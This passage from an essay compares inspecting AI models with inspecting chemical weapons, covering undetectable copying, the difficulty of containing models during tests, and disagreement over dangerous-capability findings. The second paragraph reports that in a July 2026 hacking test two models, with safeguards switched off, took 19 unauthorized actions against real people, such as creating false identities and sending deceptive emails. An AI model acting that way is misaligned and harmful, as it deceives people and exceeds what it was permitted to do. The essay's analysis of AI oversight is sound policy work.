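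| How they measure danger | Laboratory analysis | Capital ratios, which experts dispute | No agreed measure |

The biggest difference between inspecting AI models and inspecting chemical weapons is that models can be copied. An inspector at a chemical plant can compare what went in with what came out and ask about any missing tonnes. A model with a trillion parameters can fit on an ordinary one-terabyte disk, and copying it leaves nothing missing from the original. Destroying a stock of nerve gas removes the danger it posed, but an inspector who watches a company delete a model can't know whether other copies remain.

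Testing a model can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off some of their safeguards for a hacking test. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, such as creating false identities and sending deceptive emails. A chemical inspector can seal a sample in a bottle, but an AI inspector needs a computer system that the model can't escape, which developers themselves have struggled to build.

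Inspectors would also need to agree on what they were looking for. Two competent laboratories will both identify the same sample of sarin, but two teams testing the same AI model may disagree about whether it could help someone make sarin, because the answer depends on how they question the model and how much that person already knows. A treaty could avoid this disagreement at first by limiting computing power, but the limit would hold back a model for designing medicines as much as one for attacking power stations.
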